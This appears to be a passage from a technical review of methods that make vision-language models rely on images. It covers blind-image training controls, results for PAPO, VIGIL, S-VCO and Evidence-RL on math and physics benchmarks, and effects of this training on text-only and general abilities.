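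Learning the answer format explains only part of the gain. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 90% of the format reward, further training added 21.2 points on MMK12 with real pictures and 19.1 with black ones. On MathVerse it added 9.6 and 3.9, so real pictures accounted for more than half of the later gain there. Real pictures also clearly helped Qwen3-VL-4B on two other physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench. Training with black pictures therefore reproduces a large part of the gain on many tests, but not on all.

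### A gain that needs the picture only at test time

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, repeated the comparison on Geometry3K with three random seeds per condition and a frozen vision encoder. Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at 17.5% and gained 23.8 points with real training pictures, 12.5 with grey ones and 13.7 with none. The gain with grey pictures was therefore 52% of the gain with real ones, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it was 78%. These shares are close to the 50% and 86% from Zhang, Peng and colleagues' figures for the same training set.

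In a fourth run, the model received a text description of each picture instead of the picture itself and gained 17.1 points, 72% of the full gain. This supports the caution about the remainder, since some of what real pictures add is information for solving the problem that text can also supply.

When Ye, Jiang and colleagues tested the same models with grey images or no images, no run gained more than 4.4 points over the untrained model. The blind-trained models thus used the pictures at test time, although they had seen none in training. Removing the picture from a trained model would have made their gain look visual.

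Training on Geometry3K also improved the smaller model's ability to read the coordinate of a point marked with an arrow, by 14.3 points with real pictures and 13.8 with grey ones. The model hardly improved at locating a point given only its name (+1.8 with real pictures and −2.8 with grey ones). It could presumably already read marked values, and training made it do so more reliably.

Longer training on real pictures made the model worse at locating a named point, even though its benchmark accuracy improved. In two 400-step runs that also trained the vision encoder, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while the share of image pairs in which the model located the named point in both images fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

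### Making the picture necessary

Ye, Jiang and colleagues then built a task that can't be solved from the text alone. A program draws labelled points on a coordinate grid, and the question might be "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one scene the lowest point, K8, lies at (−1, −1). In the paired scene, K8 lies at (6, −1), which changes the answer from −1 to 6. In other pairs, the change makes a different point the lowest or leaves the answer unchanged. Without the picture, the untrained model was right in only 0.3% of its attempts.

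They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 30 steps of ordinary GRPO, which rewards a correct answer and a correct format. With real training pictures, accuracy on new scenes rose by 30.5 to 33.0 percentage points, depending on the number of points in the scene. With grey training pictures, it changed by between −3.5 and +3.0 percentage points. On a separate set of scenes with 20 points, more than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps of training with real pictures and to 87.5% after 100. Over four seeds, the difference between real and grey training averaged 35.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

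A third run kept the real pictures and added a text description from which the model could read the answer. By step 30, 97 to 99% of its training answers were correct, as good as with pictures alone. But when it had to answer from the picture, it gained only 12.0 points on the 20-point scenes, against 32.3 for the model trained without descriptions. Both runs used the same pictures and reward, but the model that could earn the reward by reading the text learned much less about finding points.

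These results support the view that whether a model learns to look at the image depends on the task. They also raise the question of whether the methods in the preceding sections need to compare images, since the reward here does not. The twins are separate training examples, and GRPO scores each one's responses on their own. Rewarding correct answers was enough to teach the skill once the model had to use the picture to get them. The pairing may not be essential either, because the text would not reveal the answer for a single random scene.

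The model still improved when ordinary questions were mixed into its training. With one third of the training prompts from the new task and the rest from ViRL39K, it gained 27.5 points on 20-point scenes. It gained 33.0 points with the new task alone and lost 1.0 with ViRL39K alone. Each mixture had only one training run.

The training improved a fairly narrow skill. On an earlier test by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, pair accuracy on locating named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Scores for reading marked plots and tables in other formats changed by at most 5.3 points. These results are all for clean diagrams drawn by a program. With photographs, it is harder to guarantee that the text doesn't hint at the answer.

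### What the pair-based methods have tested

For methods that train on image pairs, a blind run shows how much of the gain from ordinary training needed pictures, but it does not test the extra reward from the pairs. PAPO, for example, rewards a model for predictions that change when a mask covers part of the picture. If the training picture is already black, the masked copy is identical, the extra reward is zero, and PAPO becomes ordinary GRPO. Testing the extra reward requires a control like Shrestha and colleagues', which computes the same reward from regions that do not matter.

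Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, ran such a control on a reward for attending to the non-white parts of a physics diagram. On Molmo2, a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three physics benchmarks was 10.7% with rewards for format and correctness and 11.5% with the attention reward added. When they replaced the map of non-white areas with random masks, accuracy was between 11.4 and 12.1%, so it made no difference which areas the reward favoured. Adding noise to the attention scores lowered accuracy to 6.6% or less. Lilienthal and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward has to reflect the model's real attention. The result shows more directly that a noisy reward does harm, since accuracy also fell below that of the run with no attention reward.

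Other methods have come closer to this control or further from it, as the next table shows.

| Method | What the comparison changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient loss of Teney and colleagues | Paired the pictures at random | True pairs scored 1.3 points higher |
| PAPO | Masked conspicuous patches instead of random ones | Random patches worked better |
| *DeFacto* | Removed the rewards for "unknown" and for choosing the right boxes | Accuracy fell, but either reward could be the cause |
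| VIGIL, by Xiao and colleagues | Removed the loss that compares sight with blocked sight | Accuracy fell |
| *Evidence-RL* | Removed the evidence margin | Accuracy fell |

Only the comparison by Teney and colleagues breaks the link between the training signal and the evidence while keeping everything else the same, and the gain that held up in that comparison was small. Removing a term, as in the last three rows, shows that the term helps but not why. It could help by regularizing training, as the zero scores did in 2020, or by preventing a failure unrelated to the images.

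*Evidence-RL* checked its signal against wrong regions before training. In an untrained model, the signal was 1.534 for the evidence region, 0.566 for random regions and 0.319 for objects of the wrong category, so the reward responds to the right object. But this check cannot show whether a model trained on a random object's box would have improved less. Training such a model would also give a sounder comparison than the correctness-only baseline, which may simply have stopped reasoning before it answered.

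The mDPO paper includes a blind control only for ordinary preference training, so that control does not test the comparison between images that mDPO adds.

Some evidence for these methods is circular because it measures the quantity that training increased. VIGIL trains a model to widen the gap between a response's probability with and without visual input, so a wider gap afterwards shows only that the optimisation worked. HII-DPO's test on masked objects is also circular, though less strictly, because it uses the same kind of mask as its training. Medical studies can make the test stronger by varying what they remove. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) compares masks over the evidence with random masks of the same area, and also tries blank, blurred, shuffled and swapped images. These checks can separate reliance on the evidence from a reaction to masks in general, but they test only the finished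 model, so they do not identify what in its training produced that reliance.

For a different reason, higher scores on mathematics benchmarks are also weak evidence of better perception. Much of the reported success of PAPO, VPPO and the word-weighting methods is on tests such as MathVerse and MathVista, where blind training also does well. Their lead over ordinary GRPO cannot come from blind learning alone, since GRPO benefits from it too. But a lead of one to three points could come from steadier training as easily as from better perception.

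The most useful checks measure something that training did not target and that is hard to get from text. The clearest example is locating objects, which improved with VIGIL but not with ordinary DPO. Lee and Hwang's test with false descriptions and Zhu and colleagues' test on *VisualFLIP* also qualify, although most of the gain on *VisualFLIP* came from ordinary GRPO.

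## Effects on language ability and general skills

A language prior is mostly knowledge. For example, a model should be confident that ripe bananas are yellow without seeing a photograph. Several of the training methods work against that confidence. VIGIL's loss falls as a response becomes less probable with attention to the image blocked, and PAPO's bonus grows as a response becomes less probable with the image masked. The same network also handles conversations without images, so it could become less confident there too.

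Chen and colleagues trained older VQA systems with masked objects, and Shrestha and colleagues trained them with answer scores set to zero. Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP, where the usual answer is often wrong, but lowered it on VQA v2, where the usual answer is often right.

### Text questions before and after

Four studies tested newer models on text questions, each with a different comparison. Xiao and colleagues switched off the image input and compared VIGIL with the model before preference training on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Lee and Hwang compared selective training with ordinary training on all the data. They added HellaSwag, in which the model picks the sensible continuation of a short passage, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

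Wang and colleagues compared PAPO with plain GRPO on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and attached a random-noise image to every question. *Evidence-RL* tested its 9-billion-parameter model on eight text benchmarks, mostly of common sense and science, and reported only the average change.

| Method | Model | Test | Without the method | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMLU | 74.8 | 74.6 | −0.2 |
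| VIGIL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GSM8K | 91.3 | 91.1 | −0.2 |
| Selective training | LLaVA-1.5-13B | GSM8K | 15.33 | 14.99 | −0.34 |
| Selective training | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MMLU | 51.68 | 51.35 | −0.33 |
| Selective training | LLaVA-1.5-13B | HellaSwag | 76.09 | 76.11 | +0.02 |
| Selective training | LLaVA-1.5-13B | TruthfulQA | 45.86 | 46.01 | +0.15 |
| Selective training | ShareGPT4V-7B | GSM8K | 18.01 | 18.03 | +0.02 |
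| Selective training | ShareGPT4V-7B | MMLU | 47.62 | 47.66 | +0.04 |
| Selective training | ShareGPT4V-7B | HellaSwag | 54.78 | 56.14 | +1.36 |
| Selective training | ShareGPT4V-7B | TruthfulQA | 46.53 | 46.42 | −0.11 |
| PAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMLU-Pro with noise | 39.34 | 40.74 | +1.40 |
| PAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMLU-Pro with noise | 50.76 | 50.55 | −0.21 |
| Evidence margin | Qwen3.5-9B | Average of eight tests | | | −0.27 |

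No method lost more than 0.34 points in any row. Xiao and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.3 over three random seeds. If their figures are averages over those seeds, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.25, so the results are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 0.7 points. The *Evidence-RL* figure is an average, and results on single benchmarks may vary, since the paper reports only that none fell by more than 1.5 points.

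Lee and Hwang report the same eight figures for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA. Two different models would hardly produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error. GSM8K is also a poor test of lost ability for a model that solves only 15% of the problems, because its score has little room to fall. The largest change in Lee and Hwang's results is ShareGPT4V's 1.36-point gain on HellaSwag, a task that doesn't involve images. If chance can produce a gain of that size, it can also hide a loss.

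The largest effect in that experiment, which the PAPO rows leave out, came from plain GRPO on picture questions. It added 16 and 19 points to the two models' scores on the same questions, which were 23.23 and 31.57 before any reinforcement learning. This fits the evidence from blind training that GRPO mostly strengthens reasoning or the habit of answering in the right format. PAPO's extra term then made little difference. If it had taught the model to rely on visual tokens whatever they contain, the noise should have lowered the score. But there was no run without the noise, so its effect on either model is unknown, and pure noise is about the easiest picture to recognise as irrelevant.

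### Accuracy is an indirect test of the worry

These benchmarks can miss a drop in the model's confidence, which is the concern here, because they score only its answers. If the probability of the right option on an MMLU question falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the model still picks that option and the score does not change.

This matters most for VIGIL, because its predictions with the picture blocked became much less certain. Xiao and colleagues do not report how certain its predictions are on text-only questions, but their GSM8K result is indirect evidence that those predictions did not change in the same way. A GSM8K solution runs to many tokens and one mistake can make the answer wrong, so a model whose text predictions had become that uncertain would probably have lost more than 0.2 points.

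One explanation is that the model can distinguish the blocked state from a text-only prompt. In the blocked state, the visual tokens are still in the sequence and the question usually refers to a picture, while a text-only prompt has neither. A model that learns to give vague answers only in the blocked state keeps its knowledge for ordinary text.

### Skills with pictures

Training for better grounding could also reduce a model's general ability to answer questions about pictures. Wu and colleagues tested S-VCO on several general benchmarks, but not on any text-only ones. The table shows LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B's scores before and after three kinds of training on the same edited image pairs. GPT-4 models usually grade the open-ended answers on MMVet and LLaVABench. TextVQA tests reading text in photographs, and ScienceQA contains school science questions.

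| Benchmark | Untrained | Supervised training | DPO | S-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVet | 41.01 | 38.94 | 41.51 | 44.04 |
| LLaVABench | 74.5 | 70.7 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| TextVQA | 58.62 | 59.32 | 59.76 | 60.26 |
| ScienceQA | 74.77 | 74.77 | 73.8 | 73.87 |

S-VCO improved scores on every benchmark except ScienceQA, where the score fell slightly, by 0.9 points. ScienceQA is the closest of these benchmarks to a language test, because the base model loses only about 4% of its score when the pictures are removed. Plain DPO on the same pairs produced an equally large drop, so the comparison between images probably did not cause it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, S-VCO raised the ScienceQA score slightly, from 66.78 to 67.22.

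Supervised training on the pairs, by contrast, lowered both scores for open-ended answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the method's poor results to the lack of contrast between images. Another possible reason is that supervised training teaches the model to write like the rewritten captions in the dataset. In DPO, the preferred and rejected responses share that style, so much of the style's effect cancels out.

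Results for reinforcement learning are more mixed. *Evidence-RL* compares models on nine benchmarks and reports that PAPO's model scored 1.9 points below the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, and 0.1 below it on MMMU, but higher on the other seven. Two other models trained with reinforcement learning lost more. Perception-R1 fell by 3.0 points on MMBench and 2.5 on MMMU, and VAPO-Thinker fell by 12.0 on MathVista and 6.0 on MMMU.

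These losses can't be attributed to the visual rewards, because training on a narrow set of questions with short answers can damage general skills without any visual reward. When *Evidence-RL* trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own questions with a reward for correctness alone, the model lost 8.6 points on MMBench and 8.5 on ScienceQA. Wang and colleagues' own comparison with GRPO, which does isolate the effect of PAPO's term, shows gains on most benchmarks and a few losses, such as 1.3 points on the mathematics benchmark We-Math for the 7-billion-parameter model. On OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, PAPO added 0.9 points at both model sizes.

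Lee and Hwang's filter is the case where more emphasis on the picture clearly coincided with a loss. Its small gain on MMBench depended on keeping 70% of the examples. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 56.44 on MMBench when they kept 50% and 56.87 when they kept 30%, against 65.46 with ordinary training. They call this a slight drop, but it is about nine points. The MMVet score improved from 28.62 with all the data to 34.03 with 30%.

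Lee and Hwang trained LLaVA-1.5-7B models on different selections of the data, and the models' MMBench scores were all near 57 or near 66. A gradual loss of knowledge would also produce scores in between, so the lower-scoring models may instead have lost one habit, such as answering multiple-choice questions in the expected form.

### What may protect the language model

The methods have several safeguards in common, though the text results cover only the complete methods and cannot show which safeguard did the work.

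The most common safeguard is a frozen reference model. PAPO uses it to penalize drift from the starting point, with a weight of 0.01. The text test used this version and did not cover the variant built on DAPO, which has no such penalty. VIGIL puts the reference inside the logistic function, which weakens the push to increase visual information gain as the gain rises above its starting value. With β = 0.1, a rise of 6.0 in the gain, which Xiao and colleagues report for the most picture-dependent questions, reduces the strength of the push only from 0.50 to 0.35.

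VIGIL's gate, α, is meant to stop the training once a response depends on the picture. It is largest when the picture makes no difference to a response, even if the response shouldn't depend on the picture. Suppose a training example shows a banana and asks whether bananas contain potassium. "Yes" is equally likely with and without the picture, so α is 1 and the loss is applied at full strength, making the model less sure of a fact. This contradicts Xiao and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the text results, that their loss encourages dependence only when the picture is informative.

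The choice of data probably keeps such cases rare, because most of VIGIL's preference pairs are of kinds where the answer usually depends on the image. None of its four data categories is text-only. Lee and Hwang's training set of 665,000 examples, by contrast, includes about 40,000 text-only ones, which the filter leaves unchanged. In the filtered examples, the model still reads whole sentences.

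Small updates also help. VIGIL makes one pass over its data with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and PAPO's term has a weight of only 0.02 because doubling it made training collapse. *Evidence-RL* trained its 9-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

### Abilities the tests do not reach

Most of the text benchmarks are multiple choice, and GSM8K is scored on a single number. A model could keep all of these scores and still write worse essays, follow detailed instructions less carefully or lose track of a long conversation. LLaVABench and MMVet grade open-ended answers, but only about images and on few questions. MMVet has 218 questions, and the in-the-wild version of LLaVABench has 60 about 24 images, so a ten-point gain on the latter is weak evidence about writing in general.

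The most important gap concerns questions that come with a picture but do not need it, as when someone uploads a holiday photograph and later asks about something else in the same conversation. Tests without pictures cannot detect problems with such questions. The average text score of the model trained in *Evidence-RL* hardly changed, yet the model would not choose 20 tons as the mass of a cement truck when the question came with a blank placeholder. Models trained to decline when evidence is missing run a similar risk, since they already refuse some questions that the picture does answer.

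PAPO's noise test is the only one in the table that covers irrelevant pictures. A real photograph of the wrong thing would be harder to ignore than noise, and a misleading one would be harder still. A test of misleading pictures could follow Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, who showed models a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are. Even without grounding training, models let the picture pull them towards the wrong answer. Training that rewards dependence on the picture could make this worse, and the retention tests contain no question of this type.

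### When the picture overrides the words

The opposite failure occurs in robot control. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. These models can ignore the instruction and carry out the task that the scene suggests. A plausible cause is demonstration data in which a given scene nearly always appears with the same task. Training on image pairs did not cause this failure.

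The arithmetic mirrors the argument that Ahmed and colleagues made about ignoring pictures. The best model that ignores the words *x* has an average loss that exceeds the best possible loss by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(y \mid I) - H(y \mid I, x)$$

If the scene alone predicts the task in 95% of demonstrations, and the instruction is needed to identify it in the other 5%, ignoring the instruction raises the average cross-entropy loss by only about 0.20 nats.

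A reward for visual dependence does not stop a model from relying on the image when a question calls for general knowledge. Suppose a model sees a purple banana and answers "purple" both to "What colour is this banana?" and to "What colour are most bananas?" The second answer is wrong, but visual information gain is high for both. Testing for this error and for the opposite one, ignoring the image, requires two images and two questions. If both questions are asked with a picture of a yellow banana and again with a picture of a purple one, the right answer is "purple" only when the purple banana is paired with the question about *this* banana, and "yellow" in the other three cases. A model that ignores the image fails that one case. A model that always reports the colour it sees passes it but fails when the purple banana is paired with the question about most bananas.
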